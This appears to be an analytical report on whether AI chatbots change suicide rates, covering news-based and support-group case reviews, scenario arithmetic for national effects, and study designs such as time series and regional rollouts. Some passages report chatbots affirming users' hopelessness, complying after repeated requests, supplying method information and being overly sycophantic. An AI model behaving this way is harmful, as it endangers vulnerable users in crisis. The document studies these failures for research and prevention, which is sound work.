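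The lack of a known cause is weak evidence that the chatbot was responsible, because teenagers can hide a lot from their families and the police. Habib died about six months after OpenAI announced its improved safeguards. If the allegations are accurate, serious failures still happened after that update, but one case cannot show whether they had become less common.

### Two collections of cases

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases of psychiatric harm that people had linked to chatbots. The researchers searched Google News for terms such as "ChatGPT" paired with terms such as "suicide" and "psychosis", then screened the first 100 results of each search. They included only articles in English or French about a specific person who had got worse or reached a crisis. They would have excluded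 an article about someone a chatbot had helped through a crisis without harm.

Most of the review's figures count articles, not people, so a case that ten outlets covered counts ten times.

| Feature | Articles |
|---|---|
| Reported a death by suicide | 35 of 61 |
| Mainly relied on chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 |
| Mainly relied on police or medical documents | 1 of 61 |
| Mentioned a lawsuit | 42 of 45 |
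| Acknowledged other possible explanations | 4 of 71 |

The totals differ because the researchers could not code every feature for every article. They did not check the reports against medical or court records.

Lawsuits probably influenced which cases the review found. Its search went back to November 2022, but the earliest article it included appeared on September 16, 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued. About 90% of the articles about minors described a death, compared with 49% of those about adults. This does not mean that chatbots are more dangerous for minors, because news outlets may be more likely to cover a young person's death than an adult's recovery.

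The other collection comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed reports that people submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 185. The affected people submitted 95 of these, and others, mostly relatives and partners, submitted 90.

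Few of the reports were about suicide. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a death by suicide, while clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102. The form asked about harm, so people who had benefited from a chatbot had little reason to fill it in. Nobody verified the reports. Some of the deaths may also be among the 36 cases in the news review, so combining the two collections could count the same person twice.

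In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The timing is a reason to investigate those changes, but only 86 reports gave a date, and the number of people using chatbots was also growing. People may have been more likely to report recent harm when the form opened in August.

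### What cases can and cannot establish

One authentic chat log is enough to prove that a failure happened. If a company says that its chatbot never helps with a certain request, a single counterexample refutes the claim. A full log can also show how the failure developed, such as whether the chatbot complied after repeated requests or gradually began to affirm that life was hopeless. Testers can then write new test conversations that follow the same pattern.

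Individual cases cannot show how often failures happen, because that requires knowing how many similar conversations took place and how many of them went wrong. The 36 cases in the news review could be nearly all the serious failures in that period or a tiny fraction of them.

Individual deaths also cannot show a chatbot's net effect, because the people it helped usually leave no record. Some survivors credit a chatbot, but many may not know that they would otherwise have died. Suppose 100 users would die by suicide without a chatbot. Its good answers prevent 20 of those deaths, and its bad answers add 10 others, so 90 people die, 10 fewer than without the chatbot. Investigators might find the 10 added deaths by reading the logs, but no coroner or court has a file on the 20 people who lived. If the chatbot had saved nobody, investigators would find the same 10 deaths, but 110 people would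 have died.

Comparing the logs of people who died with those of similar users who survived would provide better evidence. If the chatbot agreed with expressions of hopelessness in 30% of the first group's logs and 10% of the second's, that would suggest a link. It would not prove that the replies caused the deaths, because people in greater danger may express more hopelessness and so give a chatbot more to agree with.

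### How investigators could judge a single case

A *psychological autopsy* reconstructs a person's state of mind and circumstances before death. Investigators interview relatives, friends and clinicians and study medical and other records. The method is limited because the people they interview know how the person died and may be looking for an explanation. They may also have known little, as in Rottenberg's case.

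A chat log partly fills this gap, because the person wrote it at the time. It is still incomplete, since people may role-play with a chatbot or leave out whatever they find most shameful. A careful investigation would combine the two sources:

1. Obtain the full log from the company, including deleted conversations, the chatbot's stored memories and the exact model version. Selected screenshots can mislead in either direction.
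2. Use interviews and records to find out when the suicidal thoughts began, and whether that was before the person started to confide in the chatbot.
3. Ask clinicians to grade every reply without telling them what happened to the user. Mixing in logs from users who survived would help to prevent hindsight from influencing the grades.
4. Send the same messages to the same model version many times, to learn whether a bad reply was a rare accident or a habit.
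5. Look for changes after particular replies, such as a canceled appointment, a new plan or a friend the person stopped contacting.
6. Consider what would probably have happened without the chatbot, including whom the person had confided in during earlier crises.

Investigators could then answer separately whether the chatbot failed, whether the failure changed what the person did, and whether the person would otherwise have lived. They can often answer the first question from the log, and sometimes the second, but the third will usually remain uncertain. In Rottenberg's case, it would help to know whether she had told anyone about earlier distress and stopped once she began talking to Harry.

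### News coverage as a risk of its own

Heavy coverage of a suicide can lead to imitation, including when the death is linked to a chatbot. These stories could add to the risk because many are about young people with whom other young people may identify, and because lawsuits put private conversations into public documents that journalists can quote. A story that explains how someone got past a chatbot's safeguards could also help another person do the same.

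The news review suggests that much of the coverage is not careful. Of the 71 articles, 29 had alarmist headlines, and 53 did not include crisis resources. Stories that mention no cause except the chatbot can also make suicide seem to have a single cause. No study appears to have measured whether this coverage has led to further suicides. Studies of other suicides suggest that the most concerning coverage is prolonged and prominent, focuses on one sympathetic person, and describes the method.

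Journalists can avoid most of these risks when reporting a chatbot's failure if they describe the kind of reply it gave without quoting it, leave out the method and mention the other difficulties in the person's life. NPR's article on Rottenberg quotes some of ChatGPT's replies, but it opens with the 988 Lifeline's number. It also includes Whiteside's point that many people in the same situation have found someone they could trust, even when that had seemed impossible.

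## Calculating how large a national shift could be

Individual deaths cannot show a chatbot's net effect on a country's suicide rate, but a short calculation can show how large that effect could be. The calculation requires the share of suicide deaths that occur among people exposed to a chatbot's response style and the amount by which that style changes their risk. Nobody has measured either number for a chatbot, so the results are scenarios rather than forecasts.

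### The formula

Suppose a country would have *D* suicides a year if a response style had no effect. The *exposure share*, *q*, is the fraction of those deaths that would occur among people who meet the style. *RR* is the rate ratio among the same people: their suicide rate with the style, divided by the rate they would have had without it. The year's deaths then come from two groups:

- People who do not meet the style: (1 − *q*) × *D*
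- People who do: *q* × *D* × *RR*

Adding the two and dividing by *D* gives the rate ratio for the whole population:

population rate ratio = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *RR* = 1 + *q*(*RR* − 1)

If *q* is 10% and *RR* is 1.10, the result is 1 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 1.01. The United States had 48,824 suicides in 2024, so a 1% rise would be about 490 more deaths a year. An *RR* of 0.90 would mean about 490 fewer.

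The value of *RR* depends on whether the style is compared with another style or with no AI. The formula assumes that the style changes risk only for people exposed to it. If some deaths lead to others, through grief or imitation, the true rise or fall would be larger.

### Why the exposure share counts deaths and not users

People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are at much higher risk than the average person, so they make up a larger share of suicides than of the population. Suppose they are 2% of the population and die by suicide at a yearly rate of 100 per 100,000, compared with 14.4 for the country. Among 100,000 people, 2,000 would confide in a chatbot, and two of them would die by suicide each year, out of 14.4 suicides in all, or 14%. Setting *q* to their 2% share of the population instead of their 14% share of suicides would understate the national effect by a factor of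 seven.

A survey of users can also lead to an overestimate of how many people discuss suicide with chatbots. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that 35% of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI at least weekly for mental health support. The sample came from a commercial online panel. The survey counted ordinary personal difficulties as "mental health concerns", so many of these people may never have mentioned suicide to a chatbot.

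Epidemiologists face the same choice when they calculate how many cases of a disease a risk factor causes. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) compares two standard formulas. Levin's uses the share of the population with the risk factor, while Miettinen's uses the share of cases with it. Levin's is generally wrong if people with the risk factor would have been at higher risk anyway.

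In a hypothetical example, 45% of people have high blood pressure, but they account for 60% of the cases of a disease, partly because they are less physically active. Removing high blood pressure would prevent 20% of cases, while Levin's formula gives 18.4%. The error is small because these people would have only slightly higher risk than average even without high blood pressure. People who disclose suicidal thoughts already have several times the average risk, so the error could be larger for them.

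Miettinen's formula uses the exposed share of deaths that actually happened, whereas *q* is the exposed share of deaths that would have happened without any effect. If *q* is 30% and the style lowers exposed people's risk by 20%, 100 deaths would fall to 94, of which 24, or 26%, would be among exposed people. The difference between the two shares is much smaller for the milder effects considered here.

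### Scenarios for the United States

Every *q* and *RR* in this table is an assumption. Each cell gives the change in the national suicide rate and the approximate number of deaths a year.

| Assumed *q* | *RR* 0.8 (assumed) | *RR* 0.9 (assumed) | *RR* 1.0 (assumed) | *RR* 1.1 (assumed) | *RR* 1.2 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.4% (200 fewer) | −0.2% (100 fewer) | 0 | +0.2% (100 more) | +0.4% (200 more) |
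| 10% | −2% (980 fewer) | −1% (490 fewer) | 0 | +1% (490 more) | +2% (980 more) |
| 30% | −6% (2,930 fewer) | −3% (1,460 fewer) | 0 | +3% (1,460 more) | +6% (2,930 more) |

The starting total is an assumption too, because the 48,824 deaths in 2024 already include whatever effect chatbots had that year.

The value of *q* depends on the style. Everyone who discloses suicidal thoughts to a chatbot encounters its usual way of responding, but very few may encounter a rare failure. Suppose people who confide in a chatbot account for 10% of suicide deaths, and one in 1,000 of them receives information about a method. Then *q* is about 0.01% for that failure. Even if the information doubled the recipients' risk, it would add only about five deaths a year. Those deaths would be a serious matter for the company, but a modest change in the chatbot's usual style could affect far more people.

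Total harm can also grow while the average conversation becomes safer. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US users sought support from AI over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The share with a harmful or inadequate reply fell from 60% to about a third, but the number with such a reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

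Those totals are probably much too high, because the failure rates came from OpenAI's tests of deliberately difficult conversations. But the national rise in deaths can also grow while *RR* falls. If *q* tripled from 3% to 9% and *RR* fell from 1.20 to 1.10, the rise would grow from 0.6% to 0.9%. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis must subtract any harm that AI prevents.

### What evidence could narrow the exposure share

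OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate. If 0.15% of 900 million users show suicidal plans or intent in a given week, and 18% of users are American, as Mengesha and colleagues assume, that is about 243,000 Americans a week. If each of them does so in four different weeks of the year, that is about 3.2 million people over the year. This group would account for 6% of US suicides if its yearly suicide rate were 100 per 100,000, and 22% if the rate were 345 per 100,000, the approximate rate for adults with serious thoughts of suicide.

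Studies of internet use before ChatGPT provide a separate check. *Online harms?* (Rodway, Tham and colleagues, 2023) examined inquests and other official investigations into the suicides of 544 people aged 10 to 19 in the UK from 2014 to 2016. It found that 24% had suicide-related online experience, such as searching for methods, posting about suicidal thoughts or being bullied online. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers counted such experience as absent when no record mentioned it, as in 352 of the other 416 cases.

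The share falls with age. *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* cites a national inquiry that found 13% among people aged 20 to 24. Rodway and colleagues cite one study that found 2% among people over 25 and another that found 15% among men aged 40 to 54.

Most people who die by suicide are over 25, so the overall share depends mostly on the figure for that age group. Applying 24%, 13% and 2% to US deaths at each age gives about 4% overall. Using 15% for everyone aged 25 or over raises this to about 15%. Searching the web is different from confiding in a chatbot, and chatbots may reach people who never searched for anything about suicide. Still, a *q* of around 10% seems plausible under both methods.

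Better evidence would have to come from the deaths themselves, but relatives and clinicians often don't know what a person did online. In *Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide*, Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians about UK patients who had died between 2011 and 2021. Clinicians reported suicide-related internet use in 8% of the cases where they could answer, but they did not know about 43% of patients. The true share could be anywhere from 4% to 47%, depending on what those patients did.

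Clinicians could learn more by asking patients while they are alive. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* suggests asking about conversations with AI on suicide and about times when a patient turned to it in a crisis. Surveys could also help, but Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) say in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* that the rate at which people intend to seek such help is unknown, and their study had only 58 participants.

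The most direct way to estimate what share of people who die by suicide had confided in a chatbot would be to have coroners or police check the devices and chatbot accounts of a random sample. If 100 of 1,000 people had done so, the 95% interval for the share would be about 8% to 12%. Locked phones and deleted chats would add uncertainty, so investigators would also need records from the chatbot companies.

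### A small steady effect and a large brief one

The pooled studies of celebrity suicides found a rise in suicides of about 13% over a median of 28 days. The United States normally has about 3,750 suicides in 28 days, so a 13% rise adds about 490 deaths, or 1% of a year's total. A chatbot with a *q* of 10% and an *RR* of 1.10 would add the same number over a year, or about 37 every 28 days.

Matching totals don't show that the two kinds of exposure act alike. Keyes, Kandula and colleagues (2021) note in *Suicide and the agent–host–environment triad* that rises in suicide after media reports are often sudden and fairly short. Part of the effect may come from the shock of the news and from everyone talking about it at once. A chatbot's usual way of talking produces neither, and users may stop noticing it.

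There may also be a threshold. In Gundlach and Stack's study of New York newspapers, suicides rose only once coverage passed a certain amount. If conversations work the same way, a slightly worse style might have no effect. But a chatbot replies to the user's own situation and may do so every night for months, so a weak influence could build up.

The timing would also depend on how the style affects people. In the contagion model by Shaman and colleagues, suicidal thoughts last about 200 days on average. If a style made more people begin to think about suicide, the number with such thoughts would keep growing for months after an update. After 200 days, it would have reached a little under two thirds of its eventual increase. If the style instead brought forward deaths that would have happened a few months later, the yearly number of suicides would rise at first and then return to about its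 old level.

The media figure shows that a 1% change in a year's suicides has a precedent, but not that a chatbot is likely to cause one.

### How benefit and harm can cancel

*RR* is an average over everyone exposed, so large differences between people can cancel out. Suppose *q* is 10%, so that about 4,880 of the year's deaths would occur among exposed people. Suppose also that the style raises risk by 20% for half of the exposed people and lowers it by 20% for the other half. If both halves start at the same risk, the style adds about 490 deaths in one half and prevents about 490 in the other. The national rate stays the same, even though the style changes whether nearly a thousand people die by suicide that year.

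The total number of suicides could stay the same if a chatbot's style comforted isolated users but kept others from calling a friend. The company could then wrongly conclude that the style did not matter. It might do better to find out who benefits and respond differently to the others.

The harm and benefit cancel exactly only if the two halves start at equal risk. If the people harmed would have accounted for 60% of the deaths among exposed people, the average *RR* is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 1.04, and the country has about 200 more suicides a year.

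Suicide rates can rise in some age groups while falling in others. Between 2014 and 2024, the US rate rose by 17% among people aged 18 to 25 and by 13% among those aged 26 to 44, but was mostly flat or falling at older ages, according to KFF. These changes began well before chatbots were common.

### A change confined to teenagers

People aged 10 to 19 accounted for 5.3% of the country's suicides in 2024, so even a large change among them would barely affect the total. According to the American Association of Suicidology, 487 people aged 10 to 14 and 2,106 aged 15 to 19 died by suicide that year.

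Suppose that 25% of suicides at ages 10 to 19 would occur among young people who confide in a chatbot, and that a change in how it talks raises their risk by 40%. Suicides in this age group would rise by 10%, or about 260 a year. The national total would rise by only 0.5%, slightly less than the difference between the two provisional counts of US suicides in 2025. An assessment of a product popular with teenagers should therefore include a separate calculation for this age group.

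### Whether small effects are plausible

A sceptic can argue that the true *RR* is too close to 1 for the scenarios to be meaningful. Suicide has many causes. Keyes and colleagues list psychiatric disorders, earlier attempts, trauma, poverty, recessions and access to lethal means, which can double or triple the risk. The wording of a chatbot's replies may have little effect by comparison. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites research showing that even predictions of suicidal behavior based on known risk factors alone are only slightly better than chance.

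Users also have other sources of help. When Ueda and colleagues asked where people usually turn with mental health concerns, nearly 60% named family and almost as many named friends. A chatbot's reply, good or bad, may matter less to someone who talks to a friend the same evening.

The sceptic's best argument is that changing suicidal thoughts may not change the number of deaths. Far more people attempt suicide than die by it, so an AI's way of talking could ease many people's suicidal thoughts, or even prevent some attempts, without changing the outcome for the few who would have died.

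These points make large effects unlikely, but they do not rule out small ones. An influence can change risk by 10% without being anyone's main reason for suicide, and it can change how many people die even if no one can predict who will. Celebrity suicides raise the suicide rate even though the people who die afterwards have many other difficulties.

Some of the people at highest risk also have less access to other help. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, 15% had no close friend to confide in. People with suicidal thoughts had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users of AI for mental health support, after adjustment for other characteristics. Among people who had used both AI and a human professional, 28% said they had seen the professional less often since starting to use AI, though the survey cannot show that AI caused this.

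Small effects would matter because so many people are exposed. If users who disclose suicidal thoughts die at a rate of 100 per 100,000 a year, an *RR* of 1.10 means one extra death a year for every 10,000 of them. No clinician or family could notice that difference, but among 4.9 million such users it would mean 490 extra deaths a year. An *RR* of 1.02 would mean about 100.

A large number of users does not show that an effect exists, because a style with an *RR* of exactly 1 changes nothing however many people use it. The evidence on response styles makes an average change of a few percent plausible in either direction, but does not establish one. By the same arithmetic, a company that lowered these users' risk by 2% would prevent about 100 deaths a year.

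## Detecting a shift in population data

A 1% change in US suicides, or about 490 deaths a year, could easily go unnoticed in national statistics, which arrive late and rise and fall for many other reasons.

### The available data

| Source | Typical delay | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional death records | 8 weeks for 78% of suicides, 19 weeks for 95% | Recent weeks look too low, and some states report later than others |
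| Final death records | About 11 months after the year ends | Some suicides appear as accidents or as deaths of unknown cause |
| Emergency-department visits | Often one day | Many attempts never lead to a visit, and the notes are brief |
| Contacts with the 988 Lifeline | Weeks to months | Totals depend on how many people know the number and how many counselors can answer |
| National Violent Death Reporting System | More than two years | Too slow to reveal a recent change |
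| Other countries' death records | Months to years | Countries have different rules for recording a suicide |

Suicides enter the US database more slowly than most other deaths because they may require a scene investigation, an autopsy or toxicology tests. In *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death*, Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen (2025) compared weekly snapshots of the database with the final records for 2023. After four weeks, the database held 85.3% of all deaths but only 33.4% of suicides.

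An analyst can correct a recent count for late records by dividing it by the share of records that has usually arrived by then. But if 75% of suicides arrive within eight weeks instead of the usual 77.6%, the corrected count will show a false fall of more than 3%. Rates are also harder to compare between 2024 and 2025 because the method for estimating the population changed, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. Final records are better, but Garnett and Zehner warn that rates may be too low in states where an unusually large share of deaths still have no settled cause.

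Emergency-department data are available sooner than death data. When the Vermont Department of Health's *Suicide Surveillance Dashboard* covered deaths only through February 2026, it already covered suicide-related emergency visits through April.

Contacts with 988 grew from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. More contacts can mean that more people are in distress, or that more people in distress are seeking help. If an update made a chatbot give out the 988 number more often, calls could rise while deaths fell, as appeared to happen after Logic's song.

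The violent-death registry is more detailed because state staff combine death certificates with coroner and police reports, but its report on 2022 deaths, *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. A company could replace its model many times in that period.

Other countries' records can show whether a change was specific to the United States. They are less useful for judging an update that reaches every country at once, because there is no unaffected country to compare against. They can also arrive late. In England, a coroner has to complete an inquest before a death can be registered as suicide.

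### The fall in emergency visits

The share of emergency visits that were for suspected suicide attempts was 7.0% lower in 2025 than in 2021, according to the CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*. The share fell by 20.8% among people aged 12 to 17, barely changed among those aged 18 to 25, and rose by between 1.4% and 15.2% in the older age groups.

The overall share fell because visits for all reasons rose by 9.3%, not because fewer people came in after an attempt. The participating hospitals recorded 13,889 suspected attempts a month in 2025, slightly more than the 13,668 in 2021. Many people avoided hospitals early in the pandemic, so 2021 is an unusual year to compare with.

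Among teenagers, the number of suspected attempts did fall, but mostly too early for AI to be the cause.

| Ages 12–17, monthly average | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits for suspected attempts | 3,800 | 3,540 | 3,225 | 3,295 |
| Visits for any reason | 381,394 | 427,278 | 440,170 | 417,568 |
| Suspected attempts per 10,000 visits | 99.6 | 82.9 | 73.3 | 78.9 |

About four fifths of the fall in the teenage share happened between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. The CDC researchers suggest that teenagers felt less disconnected once pandemic disruptions eased, and that efforts to prevent youth suicide may have helped.

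From 2024 to 2025, as chatbot use grew rapidly, the teenage share rose by almost 8%. Most of that increase came from a drop in teenagers' other visits, and suspected attempts rose by only 2%, so it would be just as wrong to blame AI for the rise in the share.

The rise among older adults is no easier to attribute to AI. At ages 55 to 64, the share eventually rose by 15.2%, but it was already up by 11.8% in 2022. Among people 65 and over, most of the 12.3% rise came after 2022, but this group probably uses chatbots less than any other adult age group. The CDC researchers note that older adults were especially likely to have lost close family and friends during these years. The hospital data also do not show which patients had used a chatbot, so they cannot link either trend to AI.

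### The smallest change that death counts can show

Even if everyone's risk stayed the same, the number of suicides would vary from year to year by chance. If the deaths are independent, a count of *D* deaths has a standard deviation of about √*D*. For 48,800 deaths, that is about 220, or 0.45%.

A comparison of two years has chance variation in both counts, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(2*D*), or about 312 deaths. The minimum detectable effect, for the usual 80% chance of finding a true change, is 2.8 times as large. As a share of *D*, this gives:

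minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/*D*)

For two years of US deaths, the result is 1.8%, or about 875 deaths. With smaller counts, only larger changes are detectable.

| Two equal periods compared | Deaths in each | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Years, whole United States | 48,800 | 1.8% |
| Quarters, whole United States | 12,200 | 3.6% |
| Months, whole United States | 4,070 | 6% |
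| Weeks, whole United States | 940 | 13% |
| Years, US ages 10–19 | 2,590 | 8% |
| Years, California | 4,200 | 6% |
| Years, Vermont | 125 | 35% |

KFF reported a rise of nearly 250 deaths in 2025, which is about 0.5% and far below the 1.8% needed to detect a shift. Even if nobody's risk changed, the totals for two years would differ by at least that much about four times in ten. Newsday reported a fall of roughly 500 deaths in 2024, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Neither change is good evidence that the underlying risk changed, and they are even weaker evidence that AI changed it.

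The rise in 2025 also does not rule out an effect from AI. If an update changed suicides by 1%, comparing the year before with the year after would detect the change only about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need a little over three years of data on deaths both before and after the update, and the chatbot would have to keep the same style throughout each period.

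If a response style reached only people who account for 10% of suicides, it would have to change their risk by 18% for the effect to be detectable in national data.

### Why real counts vary more

The calculation above gives a best case, because suicide rates also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Recessions, pandemics, celebrity suicides and new recording practices can change the count. One suicide can also contribute to another, so the deaths are not fully independent.

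In Garnett and Zehner's totals, suicides fell from 2019 to 2020 by about five times the standard deviation expected from chance alone, then rose the next year by about seven times that standard deviation.

From 2003 to 2023, the total number of suicides rose by an average of 2.3% a year, and the yearly change had a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, which would make the minimum detectable effect for a comparison of two years 1.8%. With the observed variation, the minimum is about 6%, or about 4.5% if we leave out the changes after 2019.

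Researchers can improve on this by modeling some of the other influences or by finding a comparison group that shares them. No published study appears to have done either to test whether AI use has changed the number of suicide deaths. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, for example, bases its discussion of suicide on surveys and tests of chatbots' answers. Researchers would therefore have to borrow designs from studies of other changes, such as a new crisis line or the spread of broadband.

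### Before and after a model update

An interrupted time series suits a change that happens on a known date, such as OpenAI's update of October 2025. A simple version fits this equation to monthly deaths:

log(expected deaths) = *a* + *b* × month + season + *c* × after + *d* × months since the update

Here *a* sets the starting level, *b* is the earlier trend, and "after" is 0 before the update and 1 from then on. The coefficient *c* measures a sudden jump or drop, and *d* measures a change in the trend. An update that stopped people from developing suicidal thoughts might show up mainly in *d*, because those thoughts can last for months.

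The main threat to attributing a change in suicide rates to an update is that something else changes at about the same time. News coverage of deaths linked to chatbots may surge when a company responds with an update, and that coverage could also affect suicides. Updates also follow each other closely, so the months after one often overlap with the months before the next.

This design is a poor way to measure the effect of chatbots' arrival, because people adopted them gradually. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A gradual effect is easy to confuse with an ordinary change in the trend. The growth also complicates studies of updates, because the same change in style reaches more people each month.

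A study of the 988 Lifeline's launch in July 2022 is a close precedent. Vishal Patel and two colleagues used deaths since 1999 to forecast how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the line. By the end of 2024, 35,529 had died, compared with a forecast of 39,901, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). The gap is far too large to be chance variation in the count, but its cause is uncertain.

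| Group | Rise in answered calls | Suicides compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–34, whole country | – | 11.0% lower |
| Ages 15–34, ten states where calls rose most | 146% | 18.2% lower |
| Ages 15–34, ten states where calls rose least | 24% | 10.6% lower |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | – | 4.5% lower |

The gap was larger in states where calls rose most and smaller among older people, who are less likely to use 988. Both patterns suggest that the line helped. Cancer deaths did not change significantly, and suicides among young people in England, which had no similar launch, did not fall comparably. Leaving the pandemic years out of the forecast did not remove the gap.

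But 988 probably does not explain the whole 11%. Suicides were 10.6% below the forecast even where calls rose by only 24%. If the gap grows linearly with the rise in calls, suicides would still have been about 9% below the forecast in a state with no extra calls. The forecast may have been too high, or something else may have lowered suicides everywhere.

The researchers can't be certain that the 988 hotline was the only cause of the drop in young adult suicide rates, according to Fortune (2026). Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that states where more people used 988 may also have invested more in other prevention (*Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*).

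ChatGPT came out four months after 988 launched. An analyst who used ChatGPT's release as the starting date would probably find a similar gap and could wrongly attribute it to AI. The English data are a reason to doubt that AI caused the gap, because young people in England could use ChatGPT too.

### Releasing a change in some regions first

A company could introduce a new response style in 25 randomly chosen states and wait a year before releasing it in the others. If suicides then fell by 3% in the first group and 1% in the second, the estimated effect would be a 2% fall. This *difference-in-differences* design removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a national recession.

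The comparison involves four counts instead of two, each with its own chance variation. If each half of the country has 24,400 suicides a year, the minimum detectable effect is about 3.6%, twice that of a simple before-and-after comparison. This loss of sensitivity is usually worth accepting, because national shocks can easily be larger than 3.6%.

The main threat is *spillover*, when a change in one region affects people in another. Users travel, and someone who gets better advice may support a friend in a different state. The comparison group then shares some of the effect, so the study underestimates it.

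Tiwari, Rahimian and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-Spatial Patterns of Suicide Mortality in the United States*, found signs that protective effects can spread in this way. They studied laws that let courts temporarily restrict a dangerous or suicidal person's access to firearms. They used Facebook friendships to measure how strongly each county was socially tied to states with such laws.

Counties had 0.214 fewer suicides per 100,000 people for each standard deviation of additional exposure through these social ties (95% interval 0.087 to 0.342). The researchers controlled for permanent differences between counties and compared counties in the same state and year, so a law or recession that affected a whole state equally cannot explain the result. The estimated reduction rose to 0.298 when they also controlled for distance from states with the laws.

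Tiwari and colleagues say that these associations do not establish causality. Counties with strong ties may share other influences, and the data do not show which county affects which. Still, the spillover estimate of 0.214 is about 40% as large as the 0.528 fewer suicides per 100,000 associated with having such a law in a county's own state. If 40% of a chatbot's effect reached the comparison states, a regional study would find only 60% of the true effect.

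### Outages, bans and age limits

A day-long ChatGPT outage would briefly remove it from the whole population on a date users didn't choose. But the US has only about 134 suicides a day, so comparing ten such outages with ten ordinary days would reveal only a change of about 11% or more. Using daily emergency data would lower that threshold to about 6%, because the hospitals in the CDC study recorded about 460 suspected suicide attempts a day in 2025.

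The main problem with an outage study is that a short interruption changes too little. Some users switch to another chatbot, and months of earlier conversations still influence people during the outage. An outage study also compares AI with no AI, so it cannot show which response style is better.

National bans last longer, and *Social media and suicide* (Du and Renault, 2024) lists bans and age restrictions among the changes that could help researchers identify an online platform's effects. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Italy has roughly 300 suicides in four weeks, so researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 23% or more. Far fewer people also used ChatGPT then than now.

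A ban prompted by suicides would be harder to interpret than Italy's, because unusually high suicide numbers often fall without any intervention, as they may have done on Vienna's subway. People can also evade a ban, which would make its effect look smaller.

An age limit would allow a comparison within one country. If a government barred people under 18 from companion chatbots, researchers could compare the change in suicides at ages 16 and 17 with the change at 18 and 19. Both groups live through the same recessions and news stories. But each two-year age band has only about 840 suicides a year in the United States, so the minimum detectable effect is about 19%. The main threat to the comparison is that teenagers may lie about their age. Schools may also respond to the same concerns with new programs that reach only the younger group.

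### Comparing places by how much they use AI

Researchers could check whether suicide rates changed more in counties where more people use chatbots. The main problem is that these counties differ in other ways. Their residents may be younger or richer, or may use AI because their local clinic closed. A simple correlation would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of AI.

Johnson and Persico (2024) faced this problem in *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing*, which studied the spread of fast internet across 3,118 US counties from 2000 to 2008. They compared each county with itself over time to remove permanent differences between counties, and allowed for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. They also controlled for population, race, income, poverty and unemployment.

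Suicides fell by about 1% for every ten percentage points of a county's population that gained access to broadband. Johnson and Persico attribute this mainly to economic improvement, because poverty and unemployment fell and the benefit was concentrated among people aged 25 to 64. But unemployment fell very little, and based on earlier estimates of its link to suicide, that fall would explain less than a third of the effect.

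As a check, the researchers looked at deaths that broadband should not affect, such as those from leukemia and Lyme disease, and found no significant change. In a randomization test, all the estimates produced by chance were smaller than the real one. A more flexible analysis that followed counties for several years gave a weaker, only marginally significant result. Suicides also dropped slightly in the year before the measured increase in access. This may be because the access data came from one month of the year, but suicide trends may also have already differed between counties.

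Johnson and Persico calculate that the expansion of broadband prevented between 99 and 189 deaths a year. That was less than 1% of US suicides at the time, too few to detect by comparing two national totals. A sound comparison between places can reveal an effect this small.

Their result also suggests that if AI changes local employment, comparing suicide rates across counties would combine that effect with the effect of conversations about suicide. The comparison could show AI's overall effect on suicide rates without showing whether a response style was safe.

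Du and Renault used a different approach to study Twitter. Twitter became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007. Counties where more people joined that month and followed the festival's account still had more Twitter users in 2015. They used this early boost as an *instrument*, something that affects how many people use a platform but should not affect suicide in any other way.

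The researchers predicted each county's Twitter use from the number of new festival followers. They then tested whether suicide rates changed differently between 1999–2005 and 2008–2020 in counties with higher predicted use. Because counties that send people to a technology festival may differ from others, they controlled for followers who had joined earlier, as well as for population density, age, race, poverty and unemployment.

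Counties with more Twitter use appeared to have a better trend in suicides when most of these controls were left out, but the relationship was no longer significant once they were included. A modest effect is still possible, because the estimate with all controls is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10% in the suicide rate to a rise of about 2.5% for a doubling of Twitter users.

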